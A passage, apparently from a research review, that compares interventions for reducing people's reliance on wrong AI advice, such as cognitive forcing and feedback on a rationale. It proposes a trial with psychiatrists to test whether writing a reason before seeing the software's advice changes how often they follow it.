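| Judging first | Measured by Xu and Schlicker, with no clear benefit | Not measured |
| Cognitive forcing | Measured by Buçinca, with a clear benefit, and by Ghosh, with no clear benefit over asking no questions | Not measured |
| Several options | Measured with pilots, who relied less on wrong advice | Supporting words collected in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* |
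| Feedback on a rationale | Not the focus of the study by Reicherts | Required by the design and studied in 21 people |
| Selective explanation | Calculated by Khanna, not tested | Not measured |

Cognitive forcing has the best evidence that it helps people catch errors, but that evidence comes from lay people doing a task in which the errors were visible. Feedback on a rationale is the most direct way to get people to produce reasons, but nobody has shown that it helps them reject bad advice.

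The two goals could also conflict. If the psychiatrist writes a careful argument for sertraline before seeing the software's advice, she may be less likely to follow that advice when it is wrong, but also when it is right. A trial could test this by having one group of psychiatrists write a reason, another enter only a drug, and a third do neither before seeing advice that is either right or wrong. Colleagues who didn't know which group each psychiatrist was in could then judge whether her final reason fitted the patient, and the researchers could check how much of it she had written before the advice appeared.
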